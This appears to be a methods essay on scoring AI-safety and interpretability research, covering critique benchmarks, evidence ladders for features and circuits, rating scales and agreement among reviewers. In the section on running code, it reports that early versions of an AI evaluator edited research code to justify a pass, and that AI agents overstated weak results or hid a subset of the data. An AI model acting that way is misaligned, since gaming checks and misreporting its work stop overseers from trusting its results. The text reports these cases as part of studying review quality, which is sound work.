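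By August 2026, LMCA had grown to 1,461 critiques of 560 positions. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) combined LMCA with two other tests. LMCA makes up 60% of the index. A test of logical consistency makes up 20%, checking for example that a model never rates "A and B" as more probable than A alone. Multiple-choice questions about decision theory make up the other 20%.

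The top model on LMCA on August 10, 2026, was Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, with 73.6 out of 100. Because human ratings are noisy, even a perfect reasoner would probably score only about 91. Scores had risen roughly linearly since late 2024, and Cooper and colleagues loosely expected models to start reaching that limit about a year later.

The LMCA part of the index is now the correlation between the model's overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100, with an estimated ceiling of 85, according to Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress. This replaces the distances described above. Correlation ignores constant errors, so a judge that rates every critique 0.2 too high loses no points. That is fine for ranking critiques but not for deciding whether one is good enough to publish.

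The exact wording of the rubric matters too. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) used LMCA to compare AI models before and after extra training. The prompt behind the original seven-score results was not public, so the researchers wrote their own from a condensed rubric. They warn that their losses can be compared with each other but not with the published ones.

### From a critique to a whole writeup

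LMCA raters score attacks on a text, so their rubric has to be adapted for reviewers scoring the text itself, such as a threat model or safety case. One way is for the reviewer to write down the strongest objection they can find and rate its strength and centrality. A product of 0.8 would mean that little of the writeup survives the objection. The reviewer can then base their score for evidential strength, meaning how strongly the argument supports its conclusion, on these ratings, and other reviewers can see the supposed weak point.

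The method depends on how good the reviewer is at finding objections. A writeup that makes only trivial claims would also pass easily, so the form needs other criteria.

The Alignment Journal, a new venue for mainly theoretical and conceptual work, began inviting selected papers in 2026 and accepts them mainly on correctness, insight and value. Its correctness criterion is broader than LMCA's. Arguments must be sound, and authors must present caveats as prominently as the caveats' seriousness requires, in the abstract if necessary. A paper that mentions a fatal limitation only in an appendix could get full marks for correctness under LMCA's rules, since every statement in it may be true, and still fail the journal's criterion. A rating form should therefore score whether a paper's statements are true separately from whether its conclusion is overstated.

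**Importance.** The journal's value criterion is that at least some alignment researchers should find the paper the most valuable thing they could read now. This is narrower than asking how much the work would help make AI safe. In their first announcement, the organizers warned against being too certain about a paper's long-term impact on the wider world. Reviewers can more easily judge what would help researchers today, because many reviewers are intended readers themselves. But a funder who wants to reduce risk still has to ask how much the work would help make AI safe. For a conceptual writeup, that means assuming the argument is right and asking what a developer or researcher would do differently.

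**Novelty.** The Alignment Journal does not require strict novelty, and accepts work that brings together or translates existing ideas if it offers enough insight. Novelty needs its own score because a paper can be useful without being very original. In one of the 2025 conference reviews that the journal published as examples, the reviewer called a result about random neural networks a fairly straightforward extension of known work, but still useful. A single "contribution" score would not distinguish this paper from an original one with little use.

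**Assumptions.** Reviewers should ask two separate questions, whether the author states the assumptions and whether they are reasonable. In another of the example reviews, Daniel Alexander Herrmann assesses Abram Demski's paper on when an agent that follows a particular decision theory would trust itself enough not to change its own reasoning. Herrmann notes that the theorems need strong assumptions, including that copies of an agent can recognize each other and coordinate. He welcomes Demski's openness about how far the framework was tailored to one theory, but says the tailoring limits its use for judging between rival theories. The paper would score well for stating its assumptions and less well for how widely they apply.

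The journal required these reviewers to describe the deficiency rather than just write that something was weak. The same instruction would suit a rating study. A comment box where raters name the most doubtful assumption would have a similar effect.

**Plausibility of the threat.** Before judging whether a threat is plausible, a reviewer has to establish whether the author claims that it could happen or that it probably will, because the first claim needs much less support. In an example from LMCA's rubric, an author argues that perfect memory makes AI agents potentially very dangerous, and a critic responds by describing an agent that remembers a lot and is harmless. The critique gets a very low score for centrality because the author said only that such agents could be dangerous.

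If the author claims that the harm is likely, it helps to write out the steps. If four steps are all necessary and each is 70% likely given the ones before it, the whole sequence is only 24% likely. Several independent routes to the same harm make it more likely, and an objection to one route then matters less. Raters should score plausibility separately from importance, since an unlikely catastrophe can still be worth studying.

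**Clarity.** The journal wants conceptual arguments to be "precise enough to be wrong". This requirement makes review possible, but it can exclude early work. In the comments on the announcement, a reader asked about speculative philosophy that its author is still working out, and admitted that reviewers would find it especially hard to judge. The person who replied was sympathetic but cautious, because even a slight appearance of softness could hurt a new journal. A rating study has less reputation to protect. If it includes early-stage writing, it can score clarity without requiring it.

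AI reviewers seem better at applying some of these criteria than others. In a trial at AAAI-26, a large AI conference, 22,977 submissions each received one AI review in addition to human reviews. According to the Alignment Journal, survey respondents rated the AI reviews above the human ones on six of nine qualities, and some of the largest leads were in finding technical errors and raising points that others had missed. The AI reviewers were weak at judging novelty and significance, and they tended to nitpick. In LMCA's terms, many of their objections were probably correct but not central. Most AAAI papers aren't conceptual writeups, but significance is probably no easier to judge without an experiment.

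### Raters who already have a view

LMCA's rubric tries to prevent raters from giving high scores to arguments for what they already believe. Raters have to imagine that they found the position convincing and had not yet thought of any objections. A critic who simply disagrees gets a low score. When an argument relies on an intuition, raters have to consider what the average person would find intuitive as well as their own intuitions.

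There is little evidence that raters can judge a critique's strength separately from its conclusion. In a single case, LMCA's raters largely agreed, after discussion, about the strength of a critique even though they held opposite views on whether its conclusion was correct. Cooper and colleagues also admit that their own intuitions affected some scores, and that people's intuitions are often closely related to the conclusions they accept. When a critic directly denies a contentious claim that the whole position depends on, such as the existence of God, raters can't avoid judging the conclusion. Cooper and colleagues found that this caused far less disagreement than differences of interpretation, but they accept that other raters might have given different results.

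Low disagreement is also what we'd expect if the raters shared a bias. Suppose rater j's score for critique i is

score(i, j) = q(i) + β × d(i, j) + e(i, j)

where q is the true quality of the critique, d is how much the rater doubted the position beforehand, β is how much that doubt raises the score, and e is the rater's other error. If the raters start with different views, the designer can estimate β by comparing their scores for the same critique, since q is then the same for everyone. If they all start with the same view, d no longer varies between raters, and the bias becomes part of the shared error that agreement cannot reveal. A study should therefore recruit people who disagree about the conclusions and record their views before they read anything.

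Even then, a positive β doesn't prove unfairness. A rater may doubt the position because they already know a good critique of it, the same one they are rating. A more direct test uses pairs of arguments with the same flaw and opposite conclusions. For example, one invented author could argue from a single experiment that current AI models would deceive their developers, and another could argue from an equally limited experiment that they wouldn't. A rater who gives one argument 0.7 for evidential strength and the other 0.2 is probably scoring the conclusion.

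## Criteria for interpretability findings

The experiments behind an interpretability finding can be sound and still show less than the paper claims. For example, evidence that part of a network is active on Arabic text does not establish that the network uses that part to write Arabic. The reviewer should therefore start by writing down the exact claim, and should score each claim separately if the paper makes more than one.

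### A ladder of evidence

Most evidence about what happens inside a network fits on one of four rungs.

| Rung | What the researchers show | What the reviewer must see | What may still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Selected examples | The inputs on which a component is most active all share a concept. | How the researchers chose the examples, and a random sample beside them | The component may also respond to other things. |
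| 2. Correlation | Across a broad sample, the component's activity tracks the concept. | False alarms, misses and a simple baseline | The network may not use this activity for anything. |
| 3. Intervention | Changing the component changes the output in the expected way. | The size of the effect, next to the effect of changing random components | Other components may do the same job. |
| 4. Prediction | The explanation correctly predicts behavior on new cases. | Predictions made before the test, including some where a simpler explanation predicts something else | The explanation may fail on cases further away. |

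An experiment at a higher level of evidence doesn't make up for a badly done one at a lower level. For example, we learn little about how a model processes Arabic by intervening on a component that is also active on Korean.

### Scoring a claimed feature

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) studied a tiny language model with one layer and 512 neurons. Many of the neurons had no single meaning; one, for example, responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The researchers therefore trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the layer's activity as a combination of a few features from a long list (4,096 features in the main run).

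One of these features responds to Arabic script. Two measures describe how well such a label fits:

- Specificity is the share of the feature's active tokens (words or pieces of words) that really belong to the concept.
- Sensitivity is the share of the concept's tokens on which the feature is active.

Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active. That share rose from 25% where the feature was barely active to 98% where it was strongly active. A paper that showed only the strongest examples would have made the feature seem to respond almost exclusively to Arabic script.

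The feature also missed some Arabic text, such as the prefix "al-" ("the"), and a different feature was active in exactly those places. Low sensitivity can therefore mean that the network splits a concept among several features and that each needs a narrower label.

Suppose that a million tokens include 1,300 in Arabic script, and that a feature is active on 1,000 tokens, 810 of them Arabic. Its specificity is 810/1,000, or 81%, and its sensitivity is 810/1,300, or 62%. Medical researchers define specificity differently, as the share of healthy people whom a test correctly clears. By that definition, this feature would score 99.98%, because it is inactive on all but 190 of the 998,700 non-Arabic tokens. A rating form should state which definition it uses.

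Bricken and colleagues then reached the third rung. Removing the feature's contribution made the model worse at predicting Arabic text, and setting the feature to its highest value made the model generate text that fit the label. They had picked this feature partly because Arabic script is easy to detect automatically, so they needed another way to judge the typical feature.

They used a human rating. The rater looked at examples from across the whole range of a feature's activity, formed an interpretation, and scored it on five questions:

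| Question | Points |
|---|---|
| How confident are you in your interpretation? | 0–3 |
| How well do the tokens with high activity fit it? | 0–5 |
| How well do the tokens that the feature makes more likely fit it? | 0–3 |
| If some of those tokens don't fit, are their effects clearly smaller? | 0–1 |
| How specific is the interpretation? | 0–3 |

The maximum score is 14, because a perfect score on the third question makes the fourth irrelevant. The rater scored 412 ranges of activity from 162 features and neurons without knowing which were features and which were neurons. The median was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, with 0 meaning the rater couldn't even form a guess. The team considered anything above 8 quite interpretable, though this threshold was very subjective.

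The gap is large, but the only rater was one of the paper's authors, so nobody knows whether a second rater would have given similar scores. The form also has no anchors for the points in between.

A bigger problem for anyone reusing the form is that it has no question about sensitivity. Also, only 3 of the 14 points depend on what the feature does to the output, so a feature with no sensible effect could still score 11. The form measures how easily a person can make sense of a feature, not whether the network uses it in that way.

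### Scoring a claimed circuit

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studies how GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The answer is "Mary", because John's name has already appeared twice. The circuit that the paper identifies for this task consists of 26 attention heads, components that move information from one place in a text to another. Some heads detect the repeated name, some suppress it, and others output the remaining name.

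The researchers measured performance as F, the average gap between the model's scores for the right name and the wrong one. To test the circuit alone, they knocked out every other head by replacing its activity with its average on similar sentences about three unrelated people. They set three criteria for a good circuit. Below, M is the whole model, C is the circuit, K is any set of the circuit's components, and C∖K is the circuit without K.

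- Faithfulness: the circuit performs about as well as the model, so |F(M) − F(C)| is small.
- Completeness: the circuit and the model still perform alike after losing the same components, so |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| is small for every K.
- Minimality: every component v matters in some situation. For at least one K that doesn't contain v, removing v as well makes a difference, so |F(C∖(K∪{v})) − F(C∖K)| is large.

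Imagine a model with three components. A and B can each do the whole task alone, and D does nothing. F is 4 if A or B is working and 0 otherwise. Three researchers propose three circuits:

| Proposed circuit | Faithfulness gap | Largest completeness gap | Effect of the least useful component |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| A and B | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| A, B and D | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All three circuits are perfectly faithful. But the first is incomplete, because if we remove A from both it and the model, the circuit has nothing left and scores 0, while the model still has B and scores 4. The circuit with D is not minimal, because removing D never changes the score. In the middle circuit, removing A makes no difference while B is present, but once B is gone, removing A lowers the score by 4 points.

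A component isn't necessarily idle just because knocking it out has little effect. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the name movers in GPT-2 small, which are the heads that output the name, performance fell by only 5% because backup heads took over.

The model's F was 3.56, and the circuit's was within 0.46 of that. A simpler circuit without the backup heads was within 0.1, so a reviewer who scored only faithfulness would have preferred the less complete explanation.

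Completeness is hard to test because 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. The circuit did well when the researchers removed random sets of heads or whole groups with the same function. When they searched for the worst case, they found sets that left a gap of up to 3.09 between the circuit and the full model, nearly as large as the model's entire score. Every head mattered, as minimality requires, but some by only about 1% of the original score. The circuit also covers only attention heads, although GPT-2 small could not do the task without its MLP layers. The researchers left the role of those layers for later work.

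They also predicted that if the model works by suppressing the repeated name, repeating "Mary" as well should make it choose the wrong name more often. When they added sentences such as "Mary had a good day", the share of cases in which the model preferred the wrong name rose from 0.7% to 23.4%. With an extra sentence about John instead, the share was 0.4%, so the added length did not cause the increase. This is fourth-rung evidence, but fairly weak, since the researchers admit that someone could have found these examples without knowing the circuit.

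### What later benchmarks changed

These two papers set the vocabulary, but they used very small models, and each team tested its own discovery with its own method. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark that compares interpretability methods on the same tasks and models.

They noticed that researchers used "faithfulness" for two different goals. Some wanted the parts of the network that help with a task, and others wanted every part that affects it, including those that make it worse. The benchmark therefore has two measures, both built on a ratio:

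f = (F(C) − F(nothing)) / (F(M) − F(nothing))

Here F(nothing) is the score with every component knocked out, and f = 1 means that the circuit's score matches the model's. Some heads in GPT-2 small lower the score of the correct name. If the model scores 4, an empty circuit scores 0, and a circuit without those heads scores 5, then f is 1.25. Someone looking for helpful parts would consider this better than 1, but someone who wants an accurate account of the model would count it as an error of 0.25.

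Mueller and colleagues calculate f at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the network's connections to all of them, and combine the results, so researchers can't pick only the size at which their method scores best. The benchmark also fixes which inputs supply the replacement activity, because this choice partly defines the task. A private test set uses names that don't appear in the public data. The team also trained one model to contain a known circuit, so they could check directly which connections each method found.

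In one study, features from sparse autoencoders were no better than neurons for locating the concepts a model uses in a task. Bricken and colleagues' rater had found features far easier to understand than neurons. The two studies used different models and tasks, so they don't contradict each other, but a rating form should have separate scores for how understandable a feature is and how well it captures what the network does. How much researchers have since revised their view of sparse autoencoders bears on predictive validity.

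*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that, in a competition built on the benchmark, methods that combined several techniques or filtered out components with unstable effects did particularly well at finding circuits. This suggests that a reviewer of a single circuit can also ask whether it stays the same when the researchers draw a new sample of sentences.

The wording of the task may matter as well. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tests GPT-2 on the same kind of name task. In one test, a circuit found on sentences about two people had a faithfulness of 0.07 on such sentences and −0.62 on sentences about three. The circuit did poorly even on the kind of sentences it was found on, so much of the problem is probably the method used to find it. Still, a claim about "how the model identifies names" needs evidence from more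 than one sentence pattern.

### Baselines and random networks

A finding can look impressive because the researchers didn't compare it with adequate baselines. A useful baseline for a feature is a keyword search, which may detect the concept just as well. A circuit can be compared with a random set of components of the same size, and a probe that detects a concept from the network's activity can be compared with a classifier that is given only the input words.

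A stronger control is to repeat the whole analysis on a network with random weights. Such a network has learned nothing, so if the method finds equally convincing features there, the features it finds in the trained network are not evidence of learning.

Bricken and colleagues tried this in 2023 by shuffling the weights of their small model. They also had an AI model describe each feature and then use the description to predict where the feature would be active. On this automated measure, the median feature from the shuffled network scored higher than the median feature from the trained one. Many of the shuffled network's features responded to a single word, such as "file" or "nature", which made them very easy to describe. The human rater still preferred the trained network's features, partly because features earn points on the form for sensible effects on the output.

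In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues repeated the test on language models with 70 million to about 7 billion parameters. They sampled 100 features from each sparse autoencoder, had an AI model describe them, and checked whether the descriptions helped that model recognize text that activated the features. Trained and random networks got similar scores in many settings. But the smallest random networks scored relatively low, so a control on a small model might have given false reassurance about larger ones.

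However, the automated score did not capture a difference between the features. In the trained networks, later layers had features that responded to a wider range of words, while features in the random networks stayed tied to one or a few words. Heap and colleagues recommend that researchers routinely include random networks and measure how abstract the features are.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux et al., 2025) turns the comparison into a statistical test. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found apparent brain activity related to the people's emotions. The result appeared because they had run very many comparisons without correcting for chance.

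In the test, researchers run their method on many random copies of the network and calculate

p = (1 + random copies that score at least as high) / (1 + all random copies)

If 7 of 100 random copies match the trained network, p is 8/101, or about 0.08, which misses the usual threshold of 0.05. Twenty copies are enough to get below the threshold, if none of them matches. Méloux and colleagues used 100 in each of three experiments with probes:

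| What the probe had to read | Compared with simple guessing | Compared with random networks |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a film review is positive | Every layer was clearly better. | No layer was significantly better. |
| Parts of speech, such as noun or verb | Every layer was better. | Only the middle layers were better. |
| Where a named place is on the map | Even the first layer was much better. | The final layers were better. |

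A layer that fails this test may still contain the information. Parts of speech can largely be read from the embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for words before any further processing, and much of this information survives a pass through random layers. Failing the test therefore counts against the claim that the network works out parts of speech in that layer.

In the map experiment, the random copies of the network kept the trained embeddings. Those embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in location, so the test measured only what the later layers added. A reviewer should check that the random network is a suitable baseline for the claim.

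Passing the test isn't enough either, because several explanations may fit equally well. Méloux and colleagues use an example much like A and B above, in which either of two paths can copy an input of 0 or 1 to the output. The explanations "A", "B" and "A and B" are equally faithful. Choosing the smallest faithful circuit leaves a tie between A and B, both of which are incomplete. Researchers can settle the question by intervening. Setting A to 1 while the input is 0 makes the output 1, which wouldn't happen if B were the only path. Reviewers should ask which rival explanations the researchers considered and which experiment ruled them out.

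These demands suit papers that claim to have established something. Méloux and colleagues exempt exploratory work, whose purpose is to suggest hypotheses. A first-rung paper that presents itself as exploratory can therefore still deserve a good overall score.

### Reading the paper or running the code

So far, the reviewer has had to trust that the researchers did what they describe. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) tested what changes when someone runs the code. They collected 30 pieces of interpretability research. Ten were published projects by human researchers. AI agents produced the other 20, 10 by replicating known results and 10 by working on open questions such as how a model represents sarcasm.

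The team built MechEvalAgent, an AI evaluator based on Anthropic's Claude Code. It receives the code and data as well as the written report, and gives a pass or fail on a checklist with three parts:

- Coherence: whether the conclusions match the results, the code follows the plan, the effects are large enough to matter, and the researchers report their uncertainty.
- Reproducibility: whether the code runs and is correct, and whether a fresh attempt that can't see the original report gets the same results to within 5%.
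- Generalizability: whether the finding holds for at least one example on a new model and one on new data, and whether any new method works on a similar task.

The evaluator checked each project three times, and a fail on any check counted as a fail overall. More than 90% of the projects failed at least one reproducibility item, and 80% failed at least one coherence item.

The problems are less serious than these figures suggest. Missing error bars or significance tests alone affected 80% of the projects, the same share that failed on coherence, so apparently every project that failed on coherence had this fault. All 20 AI-produced projects had it, compared with 4 of the 10 human ones. Only 23% failed to justify their main choices or conclusions, and 7% relied on effects too small to matter. The reproducibility items also penalize repeated code, which doesn't make a result false.

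Some faults were serious. One AI agent wrote that its result "strongly supports" its proposed circuit for the Mary-and-John task, although the circuit's performance was −4.2% of the model's. Another described a circuit for recognizing unanswerable questions, but knocking it out did only 0.73 times as much damage as knocking out random components. A third reported a correlation of 0.66 without saying that it had used only the first 20 examples. Using so few happened to make the result look worse, since the full dataset gave 0.72, but a reader of the report could not have noticed the problem.

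Human experts also worked through the checklist, running the code themselves, and found 87 problems. The AI evaluator found 67 of these and another 51 that the experts had missed. The two agreed on more than 80% of the items. The evaluator missed some problems that the experts caught, such as a figure that supposedly covered a whole task but came from translation alone.

The 51 extra problems warrant some caution. The experts generally agreed with the evaluator's reasoning when they read it, but they were checking a tool their own team had built. Much of the disagreement came from the item about repeated code, where the evaluator was stricter, so some of the extra problems are probably matters of taste. The published averages per project also add up to about 137 extra problems, not 51, and Bai and colleagues don't explain the difference.

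The human comparison is limited because only three experts took part, all of whom co-wrote the paper, and each project was assessed by only one of them. The study therefore can't show how often two experts would have agreed with each other, or whether the AI evaluator agreed with the experts more or less often than that.

Bai and colleagues also tested two restricted versions of the evaluator, one that saw only the written report and one that could read the code but not run it. Their agreement with the experts fell to about 45% on average, slightly below the 50% or so expected from random guessing on pass-or-fail items. The restricted evaluators tended to fail items they could not check, whereas a human reader might trust the report and pass them. The study didn't test human readers who had only the report, so 45% is not an estimate of how well they would do.

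A correctness score is weak evidence that a finding is correct if the reviewer only read the paper, because they can judge whether the conclusions follow from the reported numbers but not whether the numbers are right. The review form should have a place for reviewers to list what code or experiments they ran, and should let them answer "not checked" instead of guessing.

The experts spent an average of 2.2 hours checking each project, and 3.35 hours on those done by humans. At 2.2 hours per review, having three reviewers check each of 60 findings would take almost 400 hours. Reviewers would need less time if an AI evaluator ran the code first and gave each of them its log. The log would need spot checks, because early versions of MechEvalAgent sometimes edited the research code to justify a pass.

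### A scoring sheet for one invented finding

The sheet below uses a scale of 1 to 5. The score for evidential strength starts at the number of the rung that the evidence reaches. It loses a point if an obvious rival explanation remains untested, and another if the researchers hid a choice that affects the result. Only fourth-rung findings that an outside team has reproduced can get a 5.

The finding and all of its numbers are invented:

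> We found a feature in a small chat model that represents "the user has stated a belief" and makes the model agree with mistaken users. In all 20 of the strongest examples, the user states a belief. We tested 10,000 prompts, including 1,000 in which the user states a mistaken belief. The feature was active on 800 prompts, and in 600 of these the user stated a mistaken belief. Turning the feature off reduced agreement with mistaken users from 40% to 25%.

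The specificity is 600/800, or 75%, and the sensitivity is 600/1,000, or 60%. Nearly all of the printed examples contain the words "I think", so the feature might simply detect that phrase. Even a random network can have a feature of that kind.

One reviewer scores the paper as it stands. Another runs the code and finds that the drop in agreement from 40% to 25% comes from the first 200 mistaken-belief prompts. On all 1,000, agreement falls only from 34% to 27%. Turning off any one of 20 random features changes agreement by at most 1 percentage point. The reviewer then rewrites 100 prompts to say "my view is" instead of "I think", and the feature is active on only 12 of them.

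| Criterion | Paper only | With the code | Reason for the second score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Not checked | 2 | The feature does affect agreement, but it mostly follows a phrase, and the effect is half the reported size. |
| Evidential strength | 2 | 1 | The intervention reaches rung three. The untested phrase costs one point and the hidden choice of prompts another. |
| Reproducibility | Not checked | 2 | The code runs, but the main result shrinks on the full data. |
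| Generality | 2 | 1 | There is only one model, and the feature misses most beliefs in other words. |
| Importance | 4 | 4 | A developer could use such a feature to detect or reduce sycophancy. This score assumes that the claim is true, so the rerun doesn't change it. |
| Overall score | 3 | 2 | A smaller claim survives. |

The smaller claim is that a feature for "I think" slightly increases agreement with mistaken users. The reviewer should note the smaller claim in the comments but score the paper's original claim. Otherwise, one reviewer may score the original claim and another the smaller one, and their scores will differ even if they agree about every experiment.

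## Scales, anchors and agreement between reviewers

Two reviewers can agree completely about a piece of research and still score it 2 and 4, because one rarely goes above 3. They can also both give it a 3 and mean different things. The right type of scale and clear wording reduce both problems, but designers still have to measure the remaining disagreement.

### Four ways to record a judgment

A numeric scale, such as 1 to 5, is quick to use and lets designers compare works that no single reviewer has read side by side. Its main weakness is that some reviewers are stricter than others.

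How strict reviewers are doesn't matter if they only pick the better of two works. But their choices don't show whether either work is good, and just 20 works make 190 pairs. Allowing ties also helps. In TASTE, researchers could mark two proposals as roughly equal when they had no real preference.

The evidence is mixed on whether pairwise comparison or individual scoring works better. *Comparing LLM and human reviews of social science research* (Reinstein, Klotzbücher and Zhang, 2025) describes a study in which AI agents were much better at spotting highly cited papers when they compared manuscripts in pairs than when they rated them. In TASTE, the format made little difference to the best AI judge, which matched the researchers' preferences 60% of the time when it saw two proposals together and 58% when it scored them one at a time.

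A checklist works well for facts, such as whether the code runs. It works less well for overall quality, because a missing error bar counts as much as a fatal flaw. IOP Publishing's *Reviewer report ratings* (2026) combines a checklist with a scale. The publisher's editors rate referee reports from 1 to 5, and a report rated 5 should meet most of the conditions on a list, such as commenting on essentially every section and comparing the paper with earlier literature. Because the report only has to meet most of the conditions, an editor can excuse an irrelevant omission.

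The fourth option is a percentile rating, which compares the work with a stated group of other works.

### The Unjournal's form

The Unjournal pays experts to evaluate research publicly, mainly in economics and policy. Under its *Guidelines for evaluators*, a score of 70 means that a paper is better than 70% of the serious research in the same area that the evaluator has encountered in the last three years. Evaluators who think the research they encounter is unusually good should adjust for this.

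Reviewers rate seven things this way: the paper overall, its claims and evidence, its methods, its contribution to knowledge and practice, its logic and communication, its openness and replicability, and its usefulness for global priorities. They also use a separate scale from 0 to 5 to rate what tier of journal the paper deserves and predict what tier it will reach.

Each rating has a midpoint and a 90% credible interval, the smallest range that the evaluator thinks is 90% likely to contain the true value. For a percentile, the true value is the score they would give if they had complete evidence, knowledge and wisdom. An evaluator might give a paper's methods a 70, with an interval from 50 to 85. According to The Unjournal's *Why these guidelines/metrics?*, evaluators could once choose a five-point confidence label instead of an interval, an option the organization has since played down.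 Intervals are easier to compare because people use phrases such as "very certain" differently.

*Unjournal data update* (Reinstein, 2025) reports what it calls preliminary results from 95 evaluations of 49 papers. It measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Alpha was 0.52 for the overall rating and 0.54 for methods, but only 0.19 for contribution to knowledge and 0.03 for openness and replicability. The last figure is surprising, since replicability sounds like the most factual of the criteria. Evaluators may have weighted the parts of that rating differently, because it also covers data access, consistent numbers and reusable tools. A checklist would probably work better for this criterion.

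On the overall rating, one evaluator's midpoint fell inside another's 90% interval 64.5% of the time. Even well-calibrated intervals would contain another evaluator's midpoint less than 90% of the time, because both midpoints contain error. If the two errors are independent, normally distributed and equally large, the gap between the midpoints varies √2 times as much as either error alone, and the expected figure is about 76%. The evaluators therefore seem somewhat overconfident about overall quality. For openness and replicability, the figure was only 39%, perhaps because the evaluators weren't all judging the same thing.

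Percentiles would be harder to use in a young area of safety research, where one reviewer may have read ten papers and another a hundred. The scale's designers could name the reference group, such as the papers accepted at a particular workshop.

### Anchors that describe the work

TASTE's anchors for the overall score compare each proposal with what a certain kind of author would produce. The right-hand column offers an alternative.

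| Score | TASTE's anchor | An anchor that describes the work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A typical idea from a language model | Even if everything went to plan, nobody would learn anything useful. |
| 2 | Surprisingly good for a language model, but weak for a human | The question is worth asking, but the plan as written can't answer it. |
| 3 | The level of a scholar in a safety research program | The plan would answer only part of an important question, or all of a minor one. |
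| 4 | Such a scholar on a good day | The plan would answer an important question, but one weakness would limit the conclusion. |
| 5 | The level of an experienced full-time safety researcher | The plan would answer an important question, and the reviewer can't name a weakness that would change the conclusion. |

TASTE's anchors suited their purpose, which was to separate ordinary AI ideas from excellent ones. An AI model wrote all of the proposals, and the instructions made this fairly clear. Baig and colleagues also told reviewers to concentrate on the concepts and not just pick out text that sounded like AI.

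In a blinded comparison of AI-assisted and unassisted work, the same anchors would encourage reviewers to guess whether AI was involved. Suppose both groups of proposals deserve an average score of 3. Reviewers suspect AI involvement in 40% of the assisted proposals and 10% of the unassisted ones, and take off a point each time. The averages fall to 2.6 and 2.9, a difference of 0.3 points between groups of equal quality.

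On TASTE's scale, the boundary between AI and human ideas lies between 2 and 3, and 72% of the 1,071 overall scores were a 2 or a 3. AI-assisted work has no obvious place on such a scale. The meaning of a 1 also depends on which AI models a reviewer has used, and changes as models improve.

With the alternative anchors, reviewers score the plan as written. The earlier proposal to use a probe to detect deliberate mistakes would get a 2, and perhaps a 4 with the repair.

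Good anchors may take several drafts. *Development and Validation of a Scoring Rubric for Editorial Evaluation* describes how journal editors developed five anchors for rating peer reviews over several rounds. They drew on their organization's mission, earlier research and the reviewer guidelines of four medical journals. If the same proposal gets a 2 and a 4 in a trial, the designers should ask which words the reviewers read differently.

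### How closely TASTE's researchers agreed

Four of the ten researchers scored the three proposals for each question, spending about 90 minutes on every five questions. They then split into two pairs, discussed their disagreements for about an hour per five questions, and revised their scores. They also rated their confidence for each question as weak, medium or strong.

Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two people in the other pair, leaving out ties. This is a better test than agreement within a pair, because members of a pair may have persuaded each other. Guessing would give 50% agreement.

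| | Weak confidence | Medium | Strong | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First ratings | 56% | 49% | 59% | 53% |
| After discussion | 46% | 42% | 68% | 49% |

Discussion alone didn't improve agreement, which went from 53% to 49% across all ratings. Agreement was clearly better than chance only among the confident ratings after discussion, where it was 68%. These ratings made up 65 of the 353 comparisons. Even if the 65 were independent, the margin of error on the 68% would be about plus or minus 11 percentage points.

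To check whether discussion adds anything, Baig and colleagues also averaged each confident first rating with the discussion partner's first rating. Agreement with the other pair was 57%, no better than the 59% without averaging. With 44 comparisons, the margin of error was about 15 points, so this is only weak evidence against averaging, which normally reduces random error.

The final benchmark includes only confident post-discussion preferences in which the researcher's scores for the two proposals differed by at least two points. Each proposal appears in at most ten pairs, which left 92 pairs covering 50 of the 135 proposals. Other researchers' scores agreed with the benchmark's label on 77% of the 85 pairs without ties. Excluding the four most common proposals lowered agreement to about 70%. Three researchers supplied 79 of the 92 labels, and one of them supplied 38, so the benchmark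 mostly tests whether a judge shares the taste of a few people.

### What the filtering leaves out

Filtering removes close calls and proposals that reviewers felt unsure about. Funders need the most help with these cases, since few people need a panel to tell a 2 from a 4. A few contested cases remain in TASTE. For 16 of the 92 pairs, most comparisons with the other researchers' scores contradicted the label.

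The filter makes sense for testing AI judges, because a judge can't show any skill on pairs where the experts' preferences are close to random. It is risky when comparing two groups. Suppose there are 100 pairs, each with one AI-assisted and one unassisted proposal. Reviewers split evenly on the 80 close pairs and prefer the unassisted proposal in 15 of the 20 clear ones. The unassisted proposals win 55% of all pairs but 75% of the clear ones. Reporting only the 75% figure would make a small difference look large. Study designers should treat the result for all pairs as the main one.

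Leaving in noisy ratings can hide a real difference between two groups. Baig and colleagues also asked researchers to choose between human-written and AI-written proposals, without discussion or confidence ratings. Each kind was chosen about half the time. But the researchers also agreed with each other only about half the time, so the tie may be mostly noise. A study should always report agreement between reviewers next to a result like this.

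### AI judges against the 77%

Baig and colleagues tested 19 AI models on the 92 pairs. Anthropic's Fable 5 scored highest with 60%, followed by Kimi K3 with 59% and Grok 4.5 with 58%. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 48%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored lowest with 41%. A judge that guessed would score between about 40% and 60% in 95% of such tests, and the best of 19 guessing judges could easily match Fable 5. The best sign that Fable 5 has some skill is that its score rose from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer.

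Reviewers and models were both told to ignore how well a proposal answered its question, but the models often judged this anyway. Fable 5 chose correctly only 31% of the time when two proposals answered the same question, compared with 69% when they answered different questions. For the 18 pairs that shared a question, hiding it raised the accuracy of five leading models by 17 points on average. Many models also changed their answers when the two proposals swapped places, so anyone who uses an AI judge should run it in both orders.

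The 77% comes from ratings made after discussion, on pairs chosen because someone had a strong preference, so it doesn't measure the accuracy of a researcher working alone.

These TASTE results cover models released up to July 2026. Studies of newer models measure related skills:

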